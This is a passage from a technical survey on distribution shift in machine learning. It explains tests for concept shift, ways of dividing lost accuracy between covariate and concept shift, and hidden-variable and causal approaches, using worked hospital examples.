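2. On the fitting part, train one classifier to predict from x alone which side a record came from, and another to predict it from x and y together. The first gives an estimate of g(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). Combining the two gives an estimate of V(x, y) = p_S(y|x)/p_T(y|x), which is high if the outcome is more typical of the source than of the target for that input.
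3. From the testing part, take K target records and give each its own batch of m source records.
4. Rank each target record by its score V within its batch, weighting every record by g(x) to allow for the different mix of inputs. The rank U is the weighted share of records with lower scores, with ties broken at random.
5. Calculate T = √(12K) × (1/2 − the average of U). For a false-alarm rate of 5%, reject the hypothesis of no concept shift if T is at least 1.645.

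If p(y|x) is the same in the source and target data and the weights are right, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. If p(y|x) differs, target records tend to have lower scores than source records, and the average of U drops below 1/2.

At the hospital that treats high readings early, a patient with a high reading scores 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 if they deteriorate and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 if they stay well. All patients with low readings score 1. With accurate scores and large batches, U averages 0.41, and a hundred ranks then give a T of about 3.1, well above the threshold. At the cardiac centre every score is 1, so all the ranks are tied and U averages 1/2 despite the different mix of patients.

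The test assumes that any group of inputs with positive probability on one side has positive probability on the other. The ratio g(x) must also not be too extreme, and the error in its estimate must shrink faster than 1/√K. Errors in V do not cause false alarms in large samples, but they can make the test miss a real change. Errors in g are more serious because they can cause false alarms. In Hu and Lei's simulations, tests based on logistic regression had about the right false-alarm rate, whereas those based on random forests had too many false alarms in all four models.

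Despite the "distribution-free" in its title, the test is consistent with Shah and Peters's theorem because it requires g to be accurate, which is a substantial assumption. In the world where the ninth decimal reveals the outcome, g depends on that digit. A classifier would almost certainly miss it, and the test would wrongly report a concept shift. The test avoids this assumption only if the analyst already knows that p(x) is the same on both sides, for example because both samples come from the same experimental design. Then g is 1 everywhere, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate it.

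### No change detected and no change

Hu and Lei write that if their test does not reject, methods that assume covariate shift "may be plausible". This caution is appropriate because a test can fail to reject when p(y|x) is unchanged, when the sample is too small, or when the test cannot detect the kind of change that occurred.

Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, can miss a change even with unlimited data. It uses one regression to predict the outcome from x and another to predict D from x, then multiplies the two errors for each record and averages the products. Without concept shift, the average tends to zero. The false-alarm rate is right in large samples if, among other conditions, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. But suppose a new treatment lowers the risk by 10 points for half the patients and raises it by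 10 points for the other half, and the mix of patients is the same at both hospitals. The products then average to zero despite the concept shift. Zhu and Zhao's newer test can detect such changes because it checks a similar product at each input instead of only on average, but it still requires overlap and accurate regressions.

A confidence interval is often more useful than a test result alone. Suppose 33 of 50 patients (66%) with high readings at the second hospital deteriorate. This is close enough to the first hospital's 70% that a test would find no significant change. But the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 79%, so the risk may be the same or may have fallen by as much as 17 points. To narrow the interval to three points either side, the hospital would need outcomes for about 900 patients with high readings. Whether the wider interval is good enough depends on how large a change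 in risk would alter the patients' care.

A detected change means that outcomes differ between the hospitals for patients with the same recorded inputs. The cause could be something that neither hospital recorded. Detecting a change also does not show how much of a model's lost accuracy it explains. Any result applies only to the overlap, so even a precise finding of no change would not extend to the children at the second hospital.

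## Dividing a loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift

When the mix of inputs and p(y|x) have both changed, a developer choosing between reweighting old data and paying for new labels will want to know how much of the lost accuracy comes from each change. Several answers can be defensible, even when the analyst knows both distributions exactly.

The blood-marker model's error rate of 14% at the first hospital combines 10% for patients with low readings and 30% for the one in five with high readings. At a fourth hospital, 70% of patients have high readings, and the risks are different as well: 20% of patients with low readings deteriorate, and 40% of those with high readings. The model therefore misclassifies 20% of patients with low readings and 60% of those with high readings, and its overall error rate is 48%. To divide the rise of 34 percentage points, we also need the error rates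 that would result if only the patient mix or only the risks had changed:

| | First hospital's patient mix | Fourth hospital's patient mix |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital's risks | 14% | 24% |
| Fourth hospital's risks | 28% | 48% |

### Why the order matters

If we change the patient mix first, the error rate rises from 14% to 24%, and changing the risks then raises it to 48%. This assigns 10 points to covariate shift and 24 to concept shift. If we change the risks first, the error rate rises from 14% to 28% and then to 48%, which assigns 14 points to concept shift and 20 to covariate shift. Concept shift explains 71% of the loss in the first order and 41% in the second, so even which shift did more damage depends on the order.

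The new patient mix alone adds 10 points to the error rate, and the new risks alone add 14. The other 10 points arise only when both change, because the fourth hospital has more of the patients whose error rate rose most. A calculation that makes the changes one at a time attributes these 10 points to whichever change it makes second.

A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. It averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the two changes, and the averages are 15 points for covariate shift and 19 for concept shift. Each average includes half of the 10 joint points. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the hospitals makes it the correct one, and we could just as well report the joint points separately.

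The Shapley value has the advantage of treating source and target alike. If we change the inputs first, covariate shift accounts for 10 points when we start from the first hospital and 20 when we start from the fourth. The Shapley value attributes 15 points to covariate shift whichever hospital we start from.

When choosing a repair, it is often better to estimate how much each option would reduce the error rate. Restoring the old risks at the fourth hospital would cut the error rate by 24 points, and restoring the old patient mix would cut it by 20. These add up to more than the 34-point loss because either repair would remove the 10 joint points. Retraining would recover only 14 points, even with unlimited new labels, because the best possible model under the fourth hospital's risks flags nobody and is wrong 34% of the time.

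We can avoid the order problem by dividing the difference between the datasets instead of the loss. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, pools equal numbers of records from each side and uses the identity

I(D; X, Y) = I(D; X) + I(D; Y|X)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information the inputs give about which side a record came from, and the second is the information the outcome adds. Oda estimates them by comparing the errors of two classifiers like those in Hu and Lei's test, one given only x and the other given x and y.

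The concept term's share of the total can differ widely from the share of lost accuracy that concept shift explains. For the two hospitals, the first is only 12%, while the second is between 41% and 71%. A small concept term can also be inconclusive, because the outcome can add little when the inputs alone almost reveal which side a data point came from. Oda recommends deferring judgement in such cases.

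### Comparing losses on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the effect of concept shift on a third mix of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both source and target:

s(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

Let R_S(x) and R_T(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the source and the target. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

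- Covariate shift, source to shared: the average of R_S over s(x), minus its average over p_S(x).
- Concept shift: the average of R_T − R_S over s(x).
- Covariate shift, shared to target: the average of R_T over p_T(x), minus its average over s(x).

In the hospital example, the shared mix has 58% low and 42% high readings, and the three terms are 4.3, 18.3 and 11.4 points. The method never needs the source loss for an input that the source lacks, such as a child at a hospital that treats only adults. But the whole loss on such inputs goes into the third term, so that term can include concept shift that nobody can measure.

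The analyst also chooses the shared mix. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps only inputs whose frequencies on the two sides are similar enough, and weights them by p_S(x) + p_T(x). If the lower frequency must be at least 25% of the higher one, both readings qualify and concept shift accounts for 19 points. If the threshold is 30%, only low readings qualify and concept shift accounts for 10. Cai and colleagues avoid this version because the threshold is arbitrary, and report that in practice their conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice of shared mix.

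All these methods average the same two changes in error rate, a rise of 10 points for low readings and 30 points for high ones. The inputs-first order weights them by the target's patient mix, the opposite order uses the source's mix, and Cai and colleagues use the shared mix. With only a few kinds of input, an analyst can report the change for each instead of averaging. An average can also hide a shift. If risks rose by 10 points at both readings, the model would miss more patients with low readings and raise fewer false alarms for high ones. With equal numbers of each, these changes would cancel and the concept term would be zero.

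Cai and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts from US census records whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. Concept shift therefore explains about three quarters of the loss, and the evidence for either covariate term is weak. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so the same recorded inputs went with different chances of employment. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. (The next section discusses how the choice of recorded variables affects the answer.)

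Cai and colleagues also created covariate shifts by changing the ages in the training data. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the terms were 0.2, 0.0 and 17.2 points, and training on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were over-represented, the terms were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. They take a larger first term as a sign that reweighting may be enough, but this is a rough guide at best, because reweighting worked well in the second case even though the third term was larger than the first. They also call the division between the two covariate terms, the first and third, somewhat arbitrary.

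The method can also help explain why a repair failed. A domain-adversarial neural network learns internal features that look alike in source and target, which should reduce the harm from covariate shift. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to such features for satellite images. Compared with ordinary training, the loss from covariate shift fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from concept shift rose from about zero to 5.3. The network had made the inputs more similar but the relation between features and labels less stable. This risk is consistent with Ben-David and colleagues' theorems, under which similar inputs guarantee little unless a single classifier also works well on both source and target.

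### Attribution along a causal graph

A developer may want to know which variables changed as well as which kind of shift occurred. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They use the graph to split the joint distribution into factors, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. For every subset of factors, they estimate the loss of accuracy if only those factors had changed, and then use Shapley values to divide the total loss among the factors.

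They estimate these losses by reweighting source records. In the hospital example, giving each high reading a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each low reading a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 produces the 24% error rate that the new patients would have at the old risks. Reweighting requires the source to contain every kind of case that occurs in the target.

The method also requires the right causal graph, because the same rise in loss can have different causes. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where y equals x plus noise and the mean of x shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. In a second case, x equals y plus noise and the mean of y shifts by the same amount. For a model that predicts φx, the squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both. They want all of the rise assigned to p(x) when x causes y, and to p(y) when y causes x. If y causes x and φ is 0.5, splitting the rise between p(x) and p(y|x) would instead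 assign all of it to concept shift.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records. They removed some older patients from the data for hospitals in the US Midwest to create a known shift, trained a mortality model on the remaining records, and ran it on hospitals in the South. The method assigned 29.5% of the increase in loss to age, and retraining with more older patients closed 36.6% of the gap. This is encouraging, but the true share is unknown because the regions also differ in other ways.

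Estimated shares can also be very noisy. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients. When a model was tested against a different annotator's outlines, annotation accounted for a loss of 7.4% ± 8.9% and image acquisition for 1.6% ± 7.1%. When it was tested on scans from a different centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5% ± 9.1% and annotation for 2.6% ± 5.8%. The expected factor had the larger average in each test, but every spread is larger than its average.

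With Shapley values, the analyst no longer has to choose an order for the factors but must still choose the factors themselves. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate, to changes in the sizes of groups. If the factors are joint probabilities, such as the share of applicants who are employed and earn under $50,000, changing one means rescaling the others so that they all still add up to one, and the attribution depends on how the analyst rescales them. *ShapShift* avoids this by using conditional probabilities.

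### Testing for harm in subgroups

A small average loss of accuracy may hide a large one for some people. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another, but much worse for some group of patients. Their framework, SHIFT, tests for such groups. The user chooses a minimum group size, such as 5% of people, and a tolerable increase in the model's loss. The null hypothesis for concept shift is that it does not raise the loss by more than the tolerance in any group of at least that size, and covariate shift has a matching hypothesis. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a badly affected group and another part to test it, so that the search does not bias the result.

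SHIFT changes the inputs first. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses the same order for the main division and Shapley values only to divide each part among individual variables. The researchers compare this method to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to divide income gaps between groups in a similar way. The order matters less in narrow subgroups. For example, among patients with high readings at the fourth hospital, the mix of readings cannot change, so the whole 30-point rise is concept shift in either order.

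If SHIFT finds harm, a second stage tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain it. SHIFT flags those variables as a possible explanation when the test *fails* to reject them. A small sample can therefore produce many possible explanations, and Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to find the real cause.

This worked well for a model that predicts hospital readmissions, whose accuracy fell by 6.1 points when researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. SHIFT detected harmful shifts of both kinds and flagged the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for each. The two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the difference, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

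In a second case, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy when moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, and 19.4 points in a group that made up about half of Louisiana's records. Updating the model only for that group, using the flagged variables, gave an area under the curve of 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for retraining on everyone, but the confidence intervals overlap. SHIFT can also miss real harm. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each distribution, it detected a concept shift confined to a subgroup in 56% of runs, though the two rival tests detected it in only 26% and 6%.

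### How often concept shift explains the loss

Liu and colleagues relied on the shared-input decomposition to find that concept shift is the most common kind in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the 2023 version of their survey, they used three US census datasets, a taxi trip dataset and a traffic accident dataset. They trained 22 kinds of model in over 86,000 configurations, and divided the loss of accuracy for the best configuration of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

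Among 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift explained over half of the loss in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. (Their introduction says that 80% of the pairs are "primarily" due to concept shift, without defining the word.) They examined seven pairs in detail:

| Data | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
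|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income (artificial shift) | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

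The 87.2% figure depends partly on the method. In 17% of the pairs, concept shift explained between 50% and 60% of the loss, and a different weighting of the inputs could easily push some of these below half. The general pattern would probably hold, since the share was above 60% in most pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because many share a dataset and a source, and the survey includes only pairs with large losses. Most pairs also compare different places, and in the table's one natural comparison over time, covariate shift explained most of the loss. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how a model's accuracy changes over time when it is used in one place.

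The type of shift also affected how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy. Across models and configurations, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the artificial age shift, but only 19% between California and Puerto Rico and 4% for traffic accidents. Choosing the model that does best on the source data may therefore be little help in the target when concept shift is large.

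## How the answer depends on which variables are recorded

Whether a shift is covariate or concept depends on which inputs are chosen, and a different choice can turn one into the other. Cai and colleagues left education out of their employment model and found a concept shift between West Virginia and Maryland. At least part of that shift was a difference in education levels between the two states.

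Take all the cases that share one recorded input x, and suppose they fall into two groups, U = 0 and U = 1, that nobody recorded:

| Among cases with input x | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share with U = 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Risk if U = 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Risk if U = 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Overall risk | 26% | 66% |

The last row follows from averaging over the groups:

p(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x)

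The risk given x is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 in the source and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 in the target. An analyst who records only x therefore finds a concept shift of 40 points. If a second analyst also records U, the same change is a covariate shift, because the risk within each group is the same in the source and the target. Both findings are correct, but the first analyst would collect new labels, while the second could reweight the old data.

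The 40 points are the product of two differences, (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.2). A hidden variable like U therefore causes concept shift only if, among cases with the same recorded input, the outcome depends on U and the frequency of U changes. For example, a large difference in income between the areas two hospitals serve causes no concept shift if risk doesn't depend on income among patients with the same readings.

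Labelled data from both sides would show the rise from 26% to 66% but not where it came from. The records would look the same if there were no groups and the risk had risen for every case. So even when the data establish a concept shift, they cannot show that an unrecorded variable explains it. (A later section considers an AI model's awareness of being tested as such a variable.)

### Is every concept shift a hidden covariate shift?

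Any concept shift can be described as a covariate shift by adding some variable U that was not among the recorded inputs, but some choices of U make this description useless for prediction. If U is the domain indicator D, then p(y|x, D) cannot differ between source and target, because each value of D occurs in only one of them. But source and target then have no inputs in common, so we can't learn anything about the target from the source records. If U is the outcome itself, then x and U determine the outcome in both settings, but anyone who could record U would not need to predict it.

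The claim is informative only if U is something an analyst could record before the outcome and its values occur in both settings. Under those conditions, the claim can be false. In the hospital that treats high readings early, the risk for those patients is 20%, compared with 70% in the first hospital. Suppose that in both hospitals the risk is 10% with early treatment and 80% without it, and that the first hospital treats one in seven of these patients early and the second treats six in seven. These figures reproduce both risks, so recording the treatment turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. But if the first hospital never treats anyone early, its records contain no evidence about the effect of early treatment, and recording the treatment is no more useful than recording D.

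Recording more variables can also reveal a concept shift. Suppose the two groups each make up half of the cases at x in both the source and the target, and their risks are 10% and 90% in the source but 30% and 70% in the target. The overall risk at x is 50% in both, so only an analyst who records U will find the change.

Adding a variable can even create a concept shift. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, half the patients with a given reading deteriorate, and 80% of those who will deteriorate are referred to intensive care beforehand. The first hospital also refers 20% of the patients who will stay well, while the more cautious second hospital refers 60% of them. Among referred patients, the risk of deterioration is then 80% at the first hospital and 57% at the second. Adding referral as an input therefore creates a concept shift that is absent when the reading is the only input. Researchers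 who estimate treatment effects face a similar problem, and *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) warns that including certain covariates can introduce confounding, a difference between the groups that distorts the comparison.

### Richer inputs leave less overlap

Despite these exceptions, analysts usually have good reason to think that p(y|x) is more likely to be stable when x is more detailed. But detailed inputs also make it easier to tell source from target. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Such studies assume that, among people with the same covariates, treatment is as good as random. More covariates make this assumption more plausible, but they also make it easier to predict who received the treatment. The textbook *A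 First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same point, with an exception for M-bias, one way an extra covariate can do harm.

Their mathematical results concern two distributions of covariates, so they also apply with source and target in place of untreated and treated. They study a condition called strict overlap:

η ≤ P(D = 1|x) ≤ 1 − η

Here η is a fixed number between 0 and 0.5. With η = 0.1, every input that occurs must have at least a 10% chance of coming from each side.

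Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of patients from two hospitals and records yes-or-no facts that are unrelated to one another within each hospital. Each fact is true of 50% of patients at the first and 70% at the second. The best possible guess about a patient's hospital is right 60% of the time with one fact, 67% with five, about 90% with 40, and about 98% with 100. Strict overlap fails after only a few facts, since a patient for whom all five facts are false has only a 7% chance of coming from the second hospital.

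D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can tell the two sides apart with accuracy above 1 − η, so if a classifier is right 98% of the time, η is at most 0.02. They also bound how much the covariate means can differ between the sides. For p uncorrelated covariates, η = 0.1 and equal numbers from each side, the difference in means, averaged over the covariates, is at most 2.67/√p standard deviations, which is 0.27 for 100 covariates and 0.03 for 10,000. Few pairs of real hospitals would be that similar on 10,000 measurements, although the bound is looser if the covariates are strongly correlated.

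The trade-off depends on which variables the analyst adds. If a few variables, or a summary of them, contain all the information about which side a record came from, then overlap in that summary is enough, and adding more variables does not reduce it. In the example with U, if we pool equal numbers of source and target cases with input x, a case with U = 1 has a 78% chance of coming from the target, and a case with U = 0 has a 27% chance. Recording U therefore leaves plenty of overlap, and it removes the whole concept shift. Recording a hospital's internal ward code would remove the overlap and might not reduce the concept shift.

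### Recovering the target's risks when the variable stays hidden

Sometimes nobody can record U, but other variables contain information about it. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2023) shows that this information can be enough to identify p_T(y|x) without target labels. The source data contain the inputs X, the outcome Y, a proxy W and a "concept" C. (This use of "concept" is unrelated to concept shift.) The target data contain only X. In the paper's medical example, X is raw data such as temperature and blood cultures, C is a physician's summary of whether an infection is present and has spread, and Y is a disease. U might be income, and W the region where the patient lives.

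They assume the following:

- Within each subgroup, X affects Y only through C, and W depends on nothing except U. The subgroup itself may affect all four variables. No two variables are independent by coincidence.
- Only the sizes of the subgroups differ between source and target. Within a subgroup, all four variables have the same joint distribution on both sides.
- There are finitely many subgroups, and X and W each have at least as many categories as there are subgroups.
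- Every subgroup in the target also occurs in the source.
- The subgroups leave distinct traces. The equations below have a unique solution, and p(y|c, u) differs between any two subgroups.

For continuous data, they replace the third condition with requirements that the subgroups have sufficiently different distributions of X and W.

The method is easiest to follow if U is known in the source. Then

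p_T(y|x) ∝ Σ_u p_S(y|x, u) p_S(u|x) · p_T(u) / p_S(u)

and only the target's subgroup sizes, p_T(u), are missing. The target's inputs supply them. In the earlier example, suppose 30% of all source cases have U = 1, and input x occurs in 35% of that group and 60% of the other. Among source cases with x, 20% then have U = 1, as in the table. If x occurs in 40% of target cases and the target's share with U = 1 is π, then 0.35π + 0.6(1 − π) = 0.4, so π = 0.8. The formula now gives a risk of 66% at x, which is correct, although the analyst had no outcomes from the target and no record of U there. Assuming covariate shift in x would have given 26%.

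If U is hidden in the source too, the analyst has to reconstruct the subgroups from C and W. At a fixed value of C, X, W and Y are independent within each subgroup, so the table of X against W is a sum of one simple table per subgroup. Counting only the cases with Y = 1 multiplies each subgroup's table by p(y = 1|c, u). Comparing the two summed tables through an eigendecomposition, a standard matrix calculation, recovers these factors and each subgroup's distribution of W. The calculation does not identify which subgroup is which, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over all of them.

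The calculation also shows why the assumptions are so specific. The factor would vary with x within a subgroup if X affected Y directly, and the calculation could not separate two subgroups that had the same factor. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not prove that their conditions are necessary, but they note that the known alternatives are hardly more general. An earlier workshop paper, *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* (Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022), covers the case where the outcome affects the inputs as well.

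They ran simulations in which the share with U = 1 rose from 10% to 90%. A model trained on the source had an area under the curve of 0.69 in the target. Reweighting for covariate shift lowered this to 0.33, worse than guessing, and correcting for label shift gave 0.68. A neural network built around the assumed structure reached 0.81, compared with 0.92 when the analyst knew U in the source. A similar network without that structure did no better than the uncorrected model. With a very noisy proxy, the direct eigendecomposition method was also worse than no correction. These results suggest that the structure matters, but because the researchers generated the data to satisfy the assumptions, the results do not show how often data from real hospitals would satisfy them.

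### Using proxies in the target

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, do not reconstruct the subgroups, but they need the proxy in the target as well, plus either C in both settings or labelled data from several sources. With several sources, they look for a "bridge function", which assigns a score to each value of W so that the average score in every source equals the risk there.

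Suppose W = 1 for 80% of the cases with U = 1 and 20% of the others. In the original source, 32% of the cases with input x then have W = 1, and the risk is 26%. In a second source, where 40% of the cases with x have U = 1, the figures are 44% and 42%. The scores h₁ and h₀ have to satisfy

0.32h₁ + 0.68h₀ = 0.26
0.44h₁ + 0.56h₀ = 0.42

so h₁ = 7/6 and h₀ = −1/6. These are not probabilities, but they give the right average. In the target, 62% of the cases with x have W = 1, and the average score is 0.62 × 7/6 − 0.38 × 1/6 = 0.66.

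Because W is a noisy record of U, p(y|x, w) still changes between source and target. Adding W to the inputs and assuming covariate shift would therefore be a mistake. In the original source, the risk is 50% when W = 1 and 15% when W = 0, and applying these rates to the target would predict a risk of only 37%. Recording an imperfect measure of the hidden variable removes only part of the concept shift unless the analyst also corrects for the noise.

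When U and W are both discrete, the bridge method needs at least as many sources, and as many categories of W, as there are subgroups. The sources must also differ enough for the equations to have only one solution. If U is continuous, no finite number of sources is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues construct a bridge function that works in every source so far but fails in the next one, although two sources were enough for useful corrections in their simulations. If C is recorded in both the source and the target, U can be continuous, but every value of U in the target must also occur in the source, and the inputs must vary enough with U to reveal its effects.

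### Hidden variables without proxies

If there are no proxies, an analyst can look for a predictor that the hidden variable does not disturb. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study a linear model:

Y = β·X + γ·E + noise
X = ΘZ + ΔE + noise

The hidden variable E affects both the inputs X and the outcome Y, and its distribution changes between source and target, while the distribution of Z, which is also hidden, stays the same. A change in the spread of E can change the best linear predictor of Y from X, and reweighting the inputs will not fix this. But if Z and E affect separate combinations of the inputs, the best predictor that uses only the combinations affected by Z is the same in source and target.

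A stable predictor is not always more accurate. Suppose a feature is the sum of E and noise, has no effect on the outcome, and helps predict it only because E adds directly to the outcome. The feature's best coefficient is then the share of its variance that comes from E. If that share is 90% in the source and 20% in the target, a model trained on the source uses 0.9 where 0.2 would be best. Dropping the feature is the same as using 0, which improves the predictions because 0 is closer to 0.2 than 0.9 is. If the share in the target is 60%, 0.9 is closer to the best value, so dropping the feature makes the predictions worse.

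Dharmakeerthi and colleagues search for stable combinations by penalising those whose spread differs between source and target. This requires only source labels and target inputs, much less than the proxy methods require, but it doesn't recover p_T(y|x). It also relies on the model's assumption that E affects the inputs and the outcome in the same way in both settings, which target inputs alone cannot confirm.

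Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, drop the assumption of linearity but require several labelled sources. They assume that hidden "content" variables determine how likely each label is, while hidden "style" variables affect only how an image looks. They use the term "latent covariate shift" for a change in the distribution of content between settings that leaves p(y|content) the same.

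They prove that the data cannot identify the whole model, because content could affect the image directly or through style, and both versions can produce the same data. But the content variables are identifiable up to scale. If the sources of variation are independent and change enough across settings, nonlinear independent component analysis can separate them, and their relation to the labels shows which ones belong to content. The unknown scale is harmless because the predictor can adjust for it. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2025), the published version of the paper, states the result as "block identifiability", which generally means recovering the content variables as a group without separating them from one another.

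If the content can be recovered almost perfectly from an image, p(y|x) hardly changes under these assumptions, so the shift is close to an ordinary covariate shift in the image too. Finding the content then helps mostly because the two distributions overlap more in content than in pixels. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog share almost no pixel patterns, but they may share the content that determines the label.

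In a simulation with four sources and one target, the recovered content had a correlation of 0.96 with the true content. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on PACS, a collection of pictures in several styles, which they resampled to make label frequencies differ. The method averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training. But they report that a term that rewards confident predictions in the target added around 10 points on PACS. That term is not part of the identifiability proof, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence that the method found the true content.

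In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) find that a representation that keeps all the information about the label often does not fully determine how to adapt to the target. They obtain an identifiability guarantee by dividing the learned features into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects.

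## Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

Without target labels, an analyst needs a reason from outside the data to choose between covariate shift and label shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that knowing what causes what can provide one. They distinguish causal learning, in which a model predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, in which it predicts a cause from its effect. Anticausal learning is common. For example, a program that recognises handwritten digits predicts the cause of its input, because the writer's intention to write a particular digit produces the image.

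Their argument starts with a cause C that produces an effect E through a mechanism:

E = φ(C, N)

Here φ is a fixed function and N is noise independent of C. Together they determine p(e|c). Schölkopf and colleagues assume that p(c) and p(e|c) contain no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of genetic sequences. The basic machinery may be the same in many species even though the sequences differ.

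This independence of cause and mechanism concerns the two distributions. The variables C and E themselves usually do depend on each other. von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, give a formal version that uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Up to a constant,

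K(p(c, e)) = K(p(c)) + K(p(e|c))

so describing the two parts together is no shorter than describing them separately. The same is not generally true of p(e) and p(c|e). Suppose C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and E = C². The even spread of C is no clue that the mechanism squares its input. But half of the values of E are below 0.25, because they pile up where the curve is flat, so p(e) does contain a clue about the mechanism.

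### One change, two kinds of shift

Ticks spread Lyme disease, which can cause joint pain. Suppose one model predicts the disease from a recent tick bite and another predicts it from joint pain. Suppose also that a quarter of recently bitten patients have the disease and nobody else does. A second clinic is closer to a forest, so more of its patients have been near ticks, but the clinics are otherwise the same.

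| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tick bite | 20% | 60% |
| Risk of disease after a bite | 25% | 25% |
| Patients with the disease | 5% | 15% |
| Joint pain among patients with the disease | 80% | 80% |
| Joint pain among other patients | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of disease given joint pain | 17% | 41% |

For the first model, this change is a covariate shift. The input causes the outcome, so the mechanism is p(y|x), which stays the same while p(x) changes. For the second model, the same change is a label shift. The outcome causes the input, so the mechanism is p(x|y), and the risk for a patient with joint pain rises from 17% to 41% because the disease is more common.

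If X causes Y, a change in p(x) is no reason to expect a change in p(y|x), so covariate shift is the default assumption. If Y causes X, the default is label shift, and p(y|x) generally changes whenever p(y) or p(x|y) does, because it depends on both through Bayes' rule.

*Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* applies this argument to diagnostic models. It predicts that their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, will carry over less well to other populations if the inputs are effects of the disease. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* tested this on synthetic patients by changing the distributions of age, a gene variant and the protein tau. For all four kinds of model tested, calibration stayed stable when the model used only direct causes of impairment and got worse when it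 used effects. But the researchers generated the data from a causal model and chose which parts to change, so the result mainly confirms the reasoning and is little evidence of how often real hospitals differ in this way.

### Why unlabelled inputs might help in only one direction

The independence assumption also makes a prediction about semi-supervised learning, which adds many unlabelled inputs to a small labelled sample from the same distribution. The extra inputs improve the estimate of p(x). If X causes Y, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so they should not improve the estimate of p(y|x). If Y causes X, then

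p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x|y)

and the inputs contain traces of both the label frequencies and the mechanism. For example, a blood marker might have two separate humps in its distribution, one for healthy patients and one for ill patients. Thousands of unlabelled readings would show where the gap between the humps is, and a few labelled patients would show which hump is which. Many semi-supervised methods assume something like this, for example that points in the same cluster share a label.

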